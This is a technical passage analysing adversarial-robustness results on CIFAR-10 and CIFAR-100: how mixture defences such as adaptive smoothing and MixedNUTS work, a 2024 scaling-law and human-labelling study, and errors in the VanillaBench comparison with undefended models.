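Suppose α = 0.6 and the robust network mistakes a photograph of a cat for a dog. The accurate network gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 and the robust network gives it 0.40, so the mixture gives it 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.63. The table gives invented probabilities for "cat" and "dog", in that order, for this image and an easier one.

| Cat image | Accurate network | Robust network | Mixture | Label |
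|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, clean | 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.63 / 0.30 | Cat |
| Hard, attacked | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.12 / 0.82 | Dog |
| Easy, clean | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.92 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.03 | Cat |
| Easy, attacked | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.88 / 0.08 | 0.53 / 0.44 | Cat |

The mixture still classifies the easy image correctly under attack because the robust network's margin under attack, 0.80, is above the threshold of 0.67. The hard image is a natural error for the robust network alone. The mixture classifies it correctly without an attack but incorrectly under attack, so the natural error becomes a boundary error. Robust accuracy is the same either way.

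Under attack, a mixture probably misclassifies most of the images it had corrected, as it does the hard one. The robust network already gets these images wrong, so the attacker only has to fool the accurate network, which is easy.

### Adaptive smoothing

The best α depends on the image, because the accurate network should get more weight on clean images and the robust network should usually get more on attacked ones. In adaptive smoothing, a mixing network based on a ResNet-18 chooses α for each image using internal features from both classifiers. Bai and colleagues adapted this network from an earlier detector of attacked images and trained it on clean and attacked images, leaving the two classifiers unchanged.

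An attacker can try to fool the mixing network too, so the range of its output, α, is limited. On CIFAR-10, α stays above 0.96. Even if an attack pushes α to that limit, the robust network's answer survives if its margin is at least about 0.04, measured after both networks' scores are rescaled. The two CIFAR-100 classifiers have lower limits, 0.84 and 0.815, which raise the required margin to about 0.19 and 0.23.

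### MixedNUTS

MixedNUTS uses the same α for every image and changes the margins instead. From the accurate network it takes only the predicted label, which gets the full weight of 1 − α. The robust network's scores go through four steps:

1. Rescale the image's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Add a negative constant c and apply GELU, a smooth function that pushes negative values close to zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged.
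3. Raise the size of each result to a power p, keep its sign, and multiply by a constant s.
4. Convert the results to probabilities in the usual way.

On CIFAR-100 the constants are c = −2.14, p = 3.57 and s = 0.612, with α = 0.986. The accurate network therefore has only 1.4% of the weight, but it can override the robust network's prediction whenever the transformed margin is below 0.014.

Suppose the two highest rescaled scores are 6 and 2, and the other 98 are near zero. The transformation turns the top two into about 76 and 0, so the margin is almost 1 and the robust network determines the prediction. If the two highest scores are instead 3.0 and 2.9, they become 0.16 and 0.09. With a hundred classes, the margin is then less than 0.001, so the accurate network determines the prediction.

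Bai and colleagues chose the constants by trying 512 combinations on 1,000 test images. For each, they set α so that 98.5% of the attacked images the robust network labelled correctly stayed above the threshold. They picked the combination that left the fewest misclassified clean images above it. Changing the 98.5% shifts the balance between clean and robust accuracy without retraining, whereas TRADES needs a new network for each weight.

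On the same 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, MixedNUTS had 82.8% clean and 41.6% robust accuracy, compared with 77.6% and 39.9% for a mixture without the transformation. MixedNUTS was slightly more accurate on the other 9,000 images, at 83.11% and 41.82%, which suggests that tuning on test images did not inflate its results on the first 1,000.

### Results on both datasets

Both methods use a ResNet-152 as their accurate network. It was trained first on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then on CIFAR. It has 98.50% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.38% on CIFAR-100, with no robust accuracy on either.

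Adaptive smoothing uses the robust WideResNet-70-16 from Wang, Pang and colleagues on both datasets, and a second CIFAR-100 version uses a robust network from 2020 that was trained with extra photographs. MixedNUTS uses the same WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it uses the RaWideResNet-70-16 that Peng and colleagues described in *Robust Principles* (2023). The accuracies below are from RobustBench, and each mixture is listed under the robust network it contains.

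| Dataset | Classifier | Clean | Robust | Natural error | Boundary error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% | 6.75% | 22.56% | 75.8% |
| | + adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 4.77% | 27.17% | 71.5% |
| | Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% | 6.73% | 22.20% | 76.2% |
| | + MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 4.81% | 25.48% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.66% | 24.78% | 32.56% | 56.7% |
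| | + adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% | 14.79% | 46.49% | 45.4% |
| | + MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% | 16.92% | 41.28% | 50.3% |
| | 2020 network | 69.15% | 36.88% | 30.85% | 32.27% | 53.3% |
| | + adaptive smoothing | 80.18% | 35.15% | 19.82% | 45.03% | 43.8% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS labels 786 more unmodified images correctly than the robust network inside it. But attacks also turn 872 more of its correct labels into wrong ones, so it labels 86 fewer images correctly under attack. These totals don't identify individual images, so a few of the newly correct images could withstand attack while others that the robust network got right under attack are lost. The two-network argument above suggests that this is rare.

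The gain of 786 is also consistent with how the constants were chosen. The best combination left about half of the robust network's 2,478 clean mistakes, or roughly 1,240, below the threshold. The accurate network is probably wrong on some of those, and it also overrules some correct answers, so the gain should be smaller than 1,240.

Meeting the target of keeping 98.5% of the robust network's 42.67% AutoAttack accuracy would give 42.03%, and the mixture has 41.80%. The small shortfall could be because the margins were measured by attacking only the robust network, which can miss the smallest margins.

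### Better classifiers with worse gaps

Every mixture in the table looks worse than the robust network it contains when judged by the gap and the ratio. For MixedNUTS on CIFAR-100, the gap grows from 32.56 to 41.28 points, and the ratio falls from 56.7% to 50.3%. But it makes only 86 more mistakes per 10,000 images under attack than its robust network does.

The break-even attack rate gives a more useful comparison. Below it, the mixture has the lower expected error:

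| Mixture | Dataset | Clean gain | Robust loss | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 1.98 | 2.63 | 43.0% |
| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-10 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 58.5% |
| Adaptive smoothing | CIFAR-100 | 9.99 | 3.94 | 71.7% |
| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-100 | 7.86 | 0.86 | 90.1% |

The mixtures gain more on CIFAR-100 because the robust network makes many more natural errors there for the accurate network to correct. The two CIFAR-100 mixtures contain the same robust network, and adaptive smoothing is the better choice of the two if attackers alter fewer than about 41% of the images.

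A robust classifier can have high clean accuracy without better robust training. On CIFAR-10, both mixtures have higher clean accuracy than RobustBench's undefended WideResNet-28-10, which has 94.78%, but the robust networks inside them have only about 93.3%. MixedNUTS still loses some clean accuracy in exchange for robustness. Its clean accuracy is lower than that of the accurate network it uses, by 3.31 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.30 points on CIFAR-100.

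### The cost of a second network

A mixture has to run both networks on every image. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has 499.5 million parameters, compared with 266.9 million for the robust network alone, and needs 39% more computation per image. Adaptive smoothing needs 51% more because it also runs the mixing network. On CIFAR-10, where the robust network itself needs more computation, MixedNUTS adds 25%.

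A single network of the same total size might use that computation better. Bai and colleagues tested this by training a larger TRADES network to match the size and computation of a mixture of two smaller ones. It was no better than the original TRADES network on clean or robust accuracy. However, they kept the original training settings, which they say probably didn't suit the larger network, so a well-tuned larger network could still match the mixture.

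The mixture combines two existing networks, so anyone who has a robust network can add an accurate one without repeating weeks of adversarial training.

### Outside photographs

The accurate network was trained on ImageNet-21k, whereas the CIFAR-100 network from Wang, Pang and colleagues used no outside photographs. RobustBench marks all the mixtures as using extra data. The extra data needn't matter to a user choosing between finished classifiers, but it makes it impossible to tell from the comparison how much of the gain comes from mixing and how much from the additional photographs.

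Two experiments on CIFAR-10 avoid the problem. For MixedNUTS, Bai and colleagues mixed a normally trained WideResNet-34-10 with a TRADES network of the same architecture and tested the mixtures on 1,000 images. The mixtures gave better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than single TRADES networks with weights of 0.1 and 0.3. Mixing therefore helps even without outside data, although two intermediate weights show only roughly how TRADES trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy.

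Robust accuracy fell more in the other experiment, where Bai and colleagues used adaptive smoothing to combine an ordinary ResNet-18 with the best-known TRADES network. Clean accuracy rose from 84.92% to 91.51%, but robust accuracy fell from 53.09% to 42.66% under their strongest attack. The mixture is more accurate overall than the TRADES network alone only if attackers alter fewer than about 39% of the images.

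The same experiment shows how much a weak attack can overstate a mixture's robustness. The mixture's robust accuracy was 56.29% under 20-step PGD, 13.63 points higher than under AutoAttack. For the TRADES network alone, the difference between the two attacks is only about 3.5 points.

### Attacks on the whole mixture

An evaluation would overstate a mixture's robustness if it attacked only one of the two networks or ignored the mixing network. Bai and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring the mixing network on CIFAR-100, using the 2020 robust network, which they measured at 36.98% robust accuracy. They trained three mixing networks against increasingly strong attacks and tested each one in four ways. The last column adds an attack designed to lower α.

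| Attack used in training | Clean | PGD, mixing gradients hidden | PGD, all gradients | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, also targeting α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, mixing gradients hidden | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| PGD, all gradients | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| AutoAttack's two APGD attacks | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

If the attacker can't use the mixing network's gradients, all three classifiers look almost equally robust, but AutoAttack separates them by more than nine points. The leaderboard classifiers were trained with the strongest kind of training and tested by running AutoAttack through the whole mixture, but results for the attack that also targets α were not reported. In the last row, that attack lowered robust accuracy by only 0.14 points, so the omission probably matters little.

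MixedNUTS is harder to attack with gradients because the accurate network contributes only a label and the transformation is nearly flat for low scores. Bai and colleagues therefore built a smooth surrogate that uses the accurate network's ordinary probabilities and mostly bypasses the transformation. They computed gradients on the surrogate and tested every perturbation on the real mixture.

On CIFAR-100, the bypass lowered robust accuracy from 42.97% to 41.80%. Square Attack found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed without the bypass, but none that they missed with it. A second version of the attack, which sends the surrogate's gradients through the real mixture, gave 41.91%.

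In April 2026, RobustBench still listed the designers' own 41.80% as the best known figure, so that number doesn't come from an independent adaptive attack. The margin condition gives some reason to expect the figure to hold, but the margins also come from attacks and could be smaller than they appear. If a stronger attack fooled the mixture on another 100 images, the break-even share against the robust network alone would fall from 90.1% to 80.9%.

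Bai and colleagues report an outside test of one of their adaptive smoothing mixtures. OODRobustBench, a later benchmark, tested it against kinds of attack that its training had not included, and the mixture was more robust to them than the robust network it contains.

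## The 2024 scaling study and its human comparison

The leading CIFAR-10 network has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which examines why robust accuracy on such a simple dataset had barely passed 70%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues did more than 200 training runs, fitted a formula to some of the results and used it to choose the network's size and training data. The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however large the networks become.

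Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the images that the network had misclassified under attack, and the people got many of them wrong too. The researchers concluded that attacks within the usual budget sometimes change what an image shows. However, people also mislabel some unattacked CIFAR-10 images, so the attacks caused only part of the human error.

### The training runs

Bartoldson and colleagues used the TRADES recipe from Wang, Pang and colleagues and varied three things:

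- **Network size.** They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters.
- **Number of synthetic images.** Each network trained on between 5 million and 100 million images, and saw almost every image only once. Any benefit of a larger set therefore comes from new images and not from repetition.
- **Image quality.** They made seven sets of images with three kinds of generative model, using fewer denoising steps for the poorer sets. FID ranged from 1.65 for the best set to 35.54 for the worst.

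This made 233 combinations of network and image set, and training them took more than 10²² arithmetic operations. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because the attack has to run at every step. An ordinary training step takes about as much compute as labelling the image three times. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a TRADES step takes as much as labelling it 27 times, and that making the attacked image accounts for 21 of those.

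After each training run, the 2024 scaling study attacked the test images with 40 steps of PGD and measured the TRADES loss. Natural error and boundary error both raise this loss, so a formula that predicts the loss cannot predict the two errors separately.

### The fitted formula

The formula has the same form as one that researchers had already fitted to language models:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

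N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and the second is the loss from having too few images. E is the loss that remains when N and D are both unlimited.

Bartoldson and colleagues found A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. They let the other two constants depend on image quality:

E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

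At an FID of 0, the generated images would match the statistics of real ones, and E would be 0.48. Poorer images raise E, which lowers the best accuracy that any amount of training can reach. They also lower B, so adding more of them helps less.

Doubling the number of parameters or images cuts the corresponding term by about 15%, so the best use of extra computation is to increase both at about the same rate.

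For the leading network, N is 366 million, D is 500 million and the FID is roughly 1.65. The three terms are then 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, so E makes up about four fifths of the predicted loss. To turn a loss into an accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

robust accuracy in % = 125.8 − 75.0 × loss

A loss of 0.70 gives about 73%, close to what the network achieved.

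They fitted these constants to four of the seven image sets, and the formula still predicted the losses on two of the others. The formula fit poorly when they included the last set, which has the worst images, so they also tried a more complicated formula that covers all seven.

### What the formula changed

The formula implied that the 2023 network from Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the same amount of computation to train a smaller network on more images. The table compares the results with those of the 2017 Madry model.

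| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Clean | Robust | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, 2017 | – | 87.14% | 44.04% | 12.86% | 43.10% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 267 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 6.75% | 22.56% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller | 79 million | 93.11% | 71.59% | 6.89% | 21.52% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, larger | 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 6.32% | 19.97% |

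The smaller network has less than a third as many parameters as the 2023 network, but its robust accuracy is 0.90 points higher. Its natural error is slightly higher, so the whole gain comes from lower boundary error.

The larger network trained on 300 million different synthetic images, many of them more than once, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy.

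Robust error has fallen by 29.67 points since the Madry model, with 23.13 coming from boundary error and 6.54 from natural error. Relative to their starting points, the two errors fell by almost the same amount, 54% for boundary error and 51% for natural error. Better resistance to attacks seems to account for most of the drop in points because boundary error was much larger to begin with.

The most recent step was different. Of the 3.02 points gained since the 2023 network, only 0.43 came from lower natural error.

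### The predicted ceiling

With perfect synthetic images and the best balance of network size and data, the published constants give these accuracies:

| Operations used in training | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 78% |
| 10²⁵ | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 89% |
| Unlimited | 90% |

The leading network took just over 10²¹ operations. A billion times as much computation would add about 11 points to the first figure in the table.

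Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. They conclude that better training methods and architectures will be needed because making today's networks larger is impractical.

The figure of 10³⁰ operations is very uncertain because the curve is almost flat at that point. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded from the main fit some runs in which small networks were trained on very large sets of good images. Including those runs changes E from 0.48 to 0.49. Reaching the accuracy that the main fit predicts at 10³⁰ operations would then take more than 10³⁴ operations.

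The ceiling is more stable, but it is still an extrapolation, because it corresponds to a loss of 0.48 and the leading network's predicted loss is about 0.70. The straight line that converts loss to accuracy fits the trained networks well, but it would give 126% accuracy at a loss of zero, so the relationship must stop being linear at some point before that.

In the more complicated formula, E is 0.52, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 87% on the same line. All these accuracies are also measured with PGD, which usually gives a figure about one point higher than AutoAttack.

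Reaching 90% would also require perfect synthetic images. With images as good as the best set in the study, E is 0.56 and the ceiling is about 84%.

At the 90% ceiling, robust error would be 10 points. The leading network already has 6.32 points of natural error, so if that stayed the same, boundary error would have to fall from 19.97 points to about 4 to reach the ceiling.

*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also found diminishing returns from scale, though it measured attacks that don't use the model's gradients. Ten times as much training data lowered the attack success rate by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%. In the CIFAR-10 formula, by contrast, model size and the amount of training data matter about equally.

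### The human test

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the ceiling came from a flaw in their formula or was a real limit. They saved the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team then labelled all of them, as did GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images.

The three people labelled the images on a web page in batches of 100, at home or in the office, over several days. For each image they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They labelled the attacked version before the clean one, so each person labelled 5,258 images. GPT-4 labelled only the attacked versions.

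People's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Their high-confidence answers were usually right, and many of their low-confidence answers were right too.

To estimate accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly. This gives a human average of 90.46%. GPT-4 labelled 1,160 of the 2,629 attacked images correctly (44.12%), and the same method gives it an estimated accuracy of 85.31% on the whole test set.

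The assumption raises the human score by giving people credit for every image that the network classified correctly, so their estimated accuracy could not have been lower than the network's 73.71%. If they had mislabelled 2% of those 7,371 images, the estimate would drop by about 1.5 points. Bartoldson and colleagues describe the human figures as estimated upper bounds.

### How many human errors the attacks caused

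The human average of 90.46% means an average person mislabelled 954 of the 10,000 images. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute this shortfall to attacks that produce images that no longer fit their labels. Comparing these images with their clean versions can show how much of the shortfall the attacks caused.

An average person labelled 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, or 63.7%. If "25% lower" means 25 percentage points lower, the same person labelled 88.7% of the clean versions correctly, getting 297 images wrong without any attack and another 657 wrong because of the attack. If the phrase means a quarter lower, those figures are 396 and 558.

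The table splits the human error in the same way as the network's, with the same assumption about the other 7,371 images.

| | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading network | 6.32% | 19.97% | 26.29% |
| People, if the fall is 25 points | 2.97% | 6.57% | 9.54% |
| People, if the fall is a quarter | 3.96% | 5.58% | 9.54% |

Between 31% and 42% of the human error is therefore natural error. The attacks account for about 6 of the 10 points of the shortfall. The network has roughly twice the natural error of people and at least three times their boundary error.

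The order of the test may have made the attacks look slightly more harmful than they were. People saw the clean version of each image after studying the attacked one, which could have helped them recognise the clean version.

GPT-4's mistakes can't be split this way because it never labelled the clean versions. Some of its 1,469 mistakes could come from difficulty with tiny, blurred photographs rather than the attacks. In a preliminary test on some of the images, telling GPT-4 that they might have been attacked raised its accuracy by about 5%.

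### The 632 images that needed no attack

The network misclassifies 632 of the 2,629 images even when they are unmodified. Croce and Hein define an adversarial example only for an image that the classifier first labels correctly, and AutoAttack's code follows this definition. It runs the model on every test image, attacks only those the model labels correctly, and returns the rest unchanged.

If Bartoldson and colleagues used AutoAttack's standard output, 632 of the 2,629 images they describe as adversarial were identical to the clean versions. They don't report separate results for the changed and unchanged images.

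The attacks were therefore more effective than the average suggests. People should have answered about the same both times on the 632 unaltered images, so almost all of the fall in accuracy comes from the other 1,997, where human accuracy dropped by 28 to 33 points.

It also means that 24% of the images in the test provide no evidence about attacks, because people's mistakes on them are natural errors. These images are probably some of the hardest photographs in CIFAR-10, and a few have the wrong test label.

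The code similarly counts people as correct on all 7,371 images that survived every attack. AutoAttack returns the original image when all its attacks fail, so people had no attacked versions of these images to label. Counting people as correct on all of them assumes that people make no natural errors on these images.

### Invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues next tried to separate attacked images that still show the right object from those that don't. They called an image valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images (28%) were invalid.

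About 39% of the invalid images were "deceptive", meaning that the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. In one example, the attack gave a horse features that led both people and the network to label it a dog. The other invalid images were "ambiguous", with no object that people could clearly recognise.

Removing the 727 images leaves 9,273. The network still gets 7,371 of them right, so its robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. The human estimate rises to 96.46%. By these figures, an average person labelled about 14% of the invalid images correctly, not much better than the 10% expected from guessing.

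The rule doesn't separate images that an attack spoiled from images that were unclear or mislabelled to begin with. If nobody recognises a blurred photograph, it counts as invalid even if AutoAttack never changed it. If the test label is wrong, and both the network and the people give the true class, the image counts as "deceptive". Up to a few hundred of the 727 could be natural errors. Removing them may be reasonable, but they don't show that the attack budget is too large.

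The network's clean accuracy on the remaining images is also unknown, because it depends on how many of the 632 natural errors were removed. It could be anywhere from 93.18%, if none were removed, to 100%, if all were removed. Without this number, nobody can divide the new robust error of 20.51% into natural error and boundary error.

Removing these images can only raise the network's score, because it had misclassified all of them. The 79.49% is also not comparable with other leaderboard figures, because an attack on another network would change the images differently. It might leave some of these 727 recognisable and make others unrecognisable. A fair comparison would require people to check the attacked images for every network.

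### Why 90% is not a human limit

AutoAttack generated these perturbations to fool the network, and people then looked at the same images, so for them it was a transfer attack. Transfer attacks are usually much weaker than direct ones, as they were against the 2017 Madry network. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's answers, so a direct test of the same kind is impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't show how people would have done if the attacks had targeted humans.

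The close match between the human average and the network's predicted ceiling could therefore be a coincidence. The ceiling is an extrapolated accuracy for networks under direct attack, while the human average comes from three people classifying images made to fool a network. About a third of the human shortfall is also unrelated to attacks.

The average comes from three participants, all from the research team, so it could easily have been a few points higher or lower. They knew CIFAR-10 well, which might have made them better than most people at recognising its images. Bartoldson and colleagues put 25 of the images in a public test, the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, so that others could add to the evidence. Visitors also label the attacked version of each image before the clean one.

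RobustBench lists the same clean and robust accuracies for the two networks, so those results are on much firmer ground than the human comparison.

### Can an allowed change alter the true class?

Robust accuracy assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct label. Most researchers still accept this for CIFAR-10. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, keeps the budget of 8/255 because earlier work used it and imperceptibly small changes don't normally alter the class. For a set of greyscale medical images, it lowers the budget to 3/255 to avoid changing the true labels.

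Changes of 8/255 are often visible. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people noticed that most images attacked at 4/255 or more had been altered, and more than 80% of those attacked at 8/255. This doesn't imply that the labels are wrong, because people can notice that a picture of a horse has been altered and still see a horse.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It reports that attacks within 8/255 changed the class that people saw at a lecture in Switzerland in November 2024. Audience members chose from a short list of classes and agreed with the attacker's target. This was an uncontrolled demonstration, and the short list made it easier to agree with the attacker, but the result supports the finding that some allowed changes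 fool people too.

Whether an attack also fools people seems to depend on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which attacks on ordinary networks fooled people only when they had very little time to look. In a 2023 experiment with larger photographs, attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. If this also holds for CIFAR-10, the share of invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found could grow as robust accuracy rises.

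A change in an image's true class can also hide a mistake, because a model that keeps its old answer is now wrong but can still be scored as correct. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that altered the class human labellers chose but not the model's answer. Some of the fooled models came with a proof that their answer would not change. The researchers also found that defences against ordinary attacks make models worse at noticing such changes.

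Robust accuracy rewards a behaviour that Tramèr and colleagues criticise, which is keeping an image's original label after an attack has changed what people see in it. If an attack makes a horse look like a dog to people, a network that answers "dog" is marked wrong. The leading network lost about 280 images this way, and Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive.

A classifier might still be able to recover the original labels. The closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes that Yang and colleagues found were 54 brightness steps apart, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8. An image of a horse that looks like a dog after an attack could therefore still be much closer to the original image than to any real photograph of a dog. A classifier that used these distances would get a higher robust accuracy than people do, but it would have to label some images as something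 other than what people see.

Invalid images may also affect natural error through training. Bartoldson and colleagues train with a 10-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack, and show an example where it made a horse look partly like a dog. A network trained on such an image learns to label something close to a dog as a horse. They suggest removing invalid images from training as well, but they give only this one example and do not estimate how common the problem is.

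## VanillaBench: comparison with undefended models

The leading CIFAR-10 network mislabels 6.32% of unmodified images, but an undefended network would also mislabel some of them. *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 study by Bunzel, compares 186 RobustBench models with undefended ones to estimate how much a defence reduces clean accuracy. Of these, 98 defend CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 defend it against ℓ2 attacks and 38 defend CIFAR-100 against ℓ∞ attacks. The other 30 classify larger photographs from ImageNet.

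### The gap and the five references

Bunzel's gap is the defended model's clean accuracy minus that of an undefended reference, so a loss of clean accuracy gives a negative gap. There are five kinds of reference, and the first four come from Papers with Code, a public collection of leaderboards:

- the best undefended accuracy on the dataset, which is 99.50% for CIFAR-10 and 96.08% for CIFAR-100;
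- the median of the ten best, 99.28% and 93.80%;
- the median of all entries, 98.90% and 90.95%;
- the best accuracy up to the year in which the defended model appeared;
- the published accuracy of an undefended network with the same architecture, or a related one if nobody has published a figure for the same one.

The table shows the mean loss of clean accuracy in points, which is the gap without its minus sign.

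| Reference | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 12.01 | 7.71 | 29.47 |
| Best by year | 11.92 | 7.70 | 29.40 |
| Top-ten median | 11.79 | 7.50 | 27.19 |
| Median | 11.41 | 7.11 | 24.34 |
| Matched architecture | 7.59 | 3.50 | 17.47 |
| Exact matches only | 7.92 | 4.04 | 13.96 |

Matching the architecture reduces the mean CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ loss by about a third, from 12.01 to 7.59 points. A small part of that drop comes from leaving out the certified network with 44.73% clean accuracy, which has no architecture match. It is 54.77 points below the best undefended result, and including it accounts for 0.44 points of the 12.01 mean.

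The last two rows also cover different sets of models. Only 41 of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models have an exact match, while 96 have a match of any kind. Bunzel takes the similar CIFAR-10 means as a sign that approximate matches don't bias the result. That is weak evidence, because a bias in the matches could cancel out a difference between the two groups of models.

### One network against every reference

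Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with 20 million synthetic images. It has 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy, and VanillaBench includes an undefended network with exactly the same architecture. The last column below gives the break-even share of attacked images, at which the two networks are equally accurate, assuming that the undefended network has zero robust accuracy.

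| Reference | Undefended accuracy | Loss | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 99.50% | 7.06 | 9.5% |
| Best by 2023 | 99.50% | 7.06 | 9.5% |
| Top-ten median | 99.28% | 6.84 | 9.2% |
| Median | 98.90% | 6.46 | 8.8% |
| Same architecture | 96.00% | 3.56 | 5.0% |
| RobustBench's own undefended network | 94.78% | 2.34 | 3.4% |

The last reference, which Bunzel doesn't use, also has the same architecture. The stated drop in natural accuracy from the defence can therefore be anything from 2.34 to 7.06 points for a single network. The effect of the choice of reference looks even larger in natural errors. The defended network makes 15 times as many as the best undefended network, but only 1.4 times as many as the undefended one on RobustBench.

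### Which reference to use

To measure how much adversarial training itself reduces natural accuracy, researchers need the accuracy the same network would have had without it. The architecture match comes closest of the five. The best undefended result is unsuitable because it also reflects a different architecture and often far more training data.

For someone choosing a model today, however, the right reference is the most accurate undefended network they could use. If they can run a very large pre-trained network, that reference is the best undefended result overall, even if its architecture is different. If they have to use a small network or can't use outside data, it may be an undefended WideResNet-28-10.

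They should also look at the best defended models rather than the average, which includes many that nobody would choose now. The ten models with the highest AutoAttack accuracy fall short of the best undefended result by an average of 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 and 21.21 on CIFAR-100. Three of those ten CIFAR-100 models are mixtures that include an accurate undefended network. The other seven fall short by 24.62 points on average.

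The gap between defended and undefended models measures progress in the defended models only if the reference stays the same. Bunzel's yearly reference for CIFAR-10 jumps from 93.57% in 2018 to 99.37% in 2019. The 2017 Madry model, which the study dates to 2018, is 6.43 points below its reference, and the models from 2019 average 12.38 points below theirs. The gap nearly doubled almost entirely because the reference rose, since the defended models' clean accuracy hardly changed, from 87.14% to a mean of 86.99%.

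The 2018 reference is also much too low. *AutoAugment* (2018), which describes a way to learn useful alterations of training images, reports an error rate equivalent to 98.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Madry model's loss would be 11.36 points against that figure.

From 2020 onwards the yearly reference stays at 99.50%, so the gap changes only with the defended models' mean clean accuracy. That mean rose from 84.56% in 2020 to 93.16% in 2023, then fell to 91.42% in 2024. Three of the ten models from 2024 were trained without additional images, and the other seven average 93.74%, so the fall doesn't mean that defences began to reduce clean accuracy more.

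The two medians are less useful for these purposes. Each CIFAR leaderboard has only 20 to 22 undefended entries, and researchers tend to submit results they are proud of, so the median entry is far better than a typical network.

### Mistakes in the references

The matched figure of 17.47 points for CIFAR-100 is too high because of a mix-up between the two datasets. Many defended models use a WideResNet-70-16, but Bunzel found no published undefended accuracy for it and substituted a WideResNet-40-8 from *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016), the paper that introduced this family of networks. The WideResNet-40-8 has 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the paper gives no CIFAR-100 result for it.

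Bunzel places a CIFAR-100 model with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its undefended match, so the match must have 95.34% accuracy. That is a CIFAR-10 accuracy, which means the study compared results from different datasets. The same error explains the largest matched loss on CIFAR-100, 34.48 points for a WideResNet-70-16 with 60.86% clean accuracy, because those figures also add up to 95.34%.

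Nine of the 38 entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard use a WideResNet-70-16, three of them as part of a mixture. Judging from published results, all nine seem to have the wrong reference. Replacing it with 80.75%, the CIFAR-100 accuracy of an undefended WideResNet-28-10, lowers the mean loss from 17.47 to about 14.0 points. This is close to the 13.96 points for exact matches, so about 14 points is the better estimate.

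On CIFAR-10 the substitute distorts the results less, and in the other direction. The undefended WideResNet-28-10 has 96.00% accuracy, but the much larger WideResNet-70-16 is compared with a reference that is 0.66 points lower. This makes the defence appear to reduce clean accuracy less for large networks. Bunzel reports that one ℓ2 model, with 95.51% clean accuracy, is 0.17 points better than its undefended match. Compared with the undefended WideResNet-28-10, it would be 0.49 points worse.

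Of the study's 184 architecture matches, 94 are approximate. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, so 61% of the CIFAR matches are approximate, including 28 of the 38 on CIFAR-100. Bunzel acknowledges the problem and suggests training undefended versions of the missing networks. That would take much less computation than training the defended versions, because a TRADES training step takes about nine times as much as an ordinary one.

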